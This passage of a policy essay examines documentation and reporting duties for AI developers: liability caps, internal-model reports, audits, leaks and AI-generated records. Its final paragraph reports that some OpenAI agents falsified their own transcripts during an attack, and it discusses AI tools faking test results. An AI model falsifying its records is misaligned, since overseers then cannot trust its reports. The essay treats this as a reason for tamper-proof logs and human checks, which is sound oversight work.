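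Kierans and colleagues propose an incentive modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps American nuclear operators' liability for accidents. Developers that documented their work thoroughly would earn a federal certificate that capped their liability. This could persuade companies that a $1 million fine would not. However, a cap also reduces what a company loses if its model causes a disaster, and Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that it does nothing to limit the harm. The certificate would have to depend on tests that an outsider had repeated, or companies could obtain the cap with good paperwork alone.

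The claim that records protect careful companies is persuasive, because a developer that tested thoroughly can use them to prove it in court. A careless developer has reason not to keep records, since they would help the other side. Voluntary documentation would therefore appeal mostly to companies that are already careful, as voluntary workplace-safety standards did. That is a reason to make at least the most important records compulsory.

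### Reporting on models inside the company

Charnock and colleagues address the quarterly summaries that California and New York require without saying what they must contain. They would cover any model that a company uses for sensitive internal work, such as writing training code, even if the public can use the same model. Otherwise a company could avoid the duty by also selling the model. They propose 15 sets of questions about capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and suggest starting with four:

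- Which worrying behaviors does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The question about human review is probably the most useful to a regulator, because the answer is a number that an auditor can check against the company's code history. If the share reviewed by humans fell from 80% to 30% in three months, an official with little technical training could see that something important had changed. A company that described its safeguards only in general terms could go years without revealing such a change.

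Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Kwon and Casper show why a fixed date isn't enough. A company could assess a model in January and adjust it daily, and by March the model could have quite different abilities even though each adjustment looked minor. A trigger based on significant changes has the same problem if the company judges each change separately. Comparing the current model with the last reported version would catch small changes that add up.

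The public would get a short summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. Charnock and colleagues accept that reports are hard to verify without access to the models, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record can expose them later. California's penalties suggest the incentives can be stronger than that. If 5% of reports were audited, a developer that filed a false report to protect a $10 million gain would face an expected fine of $50,000. Exposure would also require someone to compare the report with the underlying evidence. METR makes this comparison on its visits, but only at companies that invite it.

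They also cite METR's concern that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. They propose keeping the most sensitive findings confidential. Confidentiality removes the embarrassment of publication, but a company might still avoid learning something it would have to tell a regulator.

### Objections

A documentation duty costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If audits and extra staff cost $3 million a year, that is 0.015% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 6% for one earning $50 million. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come when a company first sets up its reporting, and expect developers that already write system cards to pay less. Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because the danger depends on the model, not the company's sales. Small companies could keep their raw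 results, which is fairly cheap, while the regulator paid for their audits.

Filed records can also leak. A detailed account of a company's safeguards would help an attacker avoid them, and a government office that held such accounts from every developer would be an attractive target. New York's law restricts access to internal-use reports and exempts them from public records requests, but lets its office share them with other agencies. Regulators could reduce the danger by inspecting records on the developer's premises. So that later changes could be detected, the developer could file a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code computed from the file's contents that would change if even one character did. The fingerprint can't show that the record was true when the company wrote it.

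Documentation can also give false reassurance. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches half of the dangerous ones and never flags a safe one. Of the 95 models that pass, five are dangerous. A pass cuts the risk from 10% to about 5%, but a reader who sees a full system card and a signature may assume that it is close to zero. Developers should publish how often a test is likely to miss a danger, or say that they don't know. Charnock and colleagues add that companies might treat a list of required disclosures as the most they need to do, or point to a rival's weaker safeguards to justify their own.

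AI systems increasingly write the records. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI had generated about 90% of the company's internal code. The same tools can write test programs, grade the answers and draft the report. This makes documentation easier to produce, but it also makes reports easier to fake, including ones with thousands of plausible raw results. A record is good evidence only if it takes more effort to fake than to produce honestly, and AI could shrink that difference.

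The model might also introduce errors or deceive its developer. During the July attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts. A developer should therefore log a model's actions in a system that the model can't change, and have people check a random sample of the log against the report. An auditor who repeats the test should use separate equipment and not rely on the same model to grade the answers. The record should also say which parts an AI system wrote and who checked them, so that a signature doesn't imply a human review that never took place.
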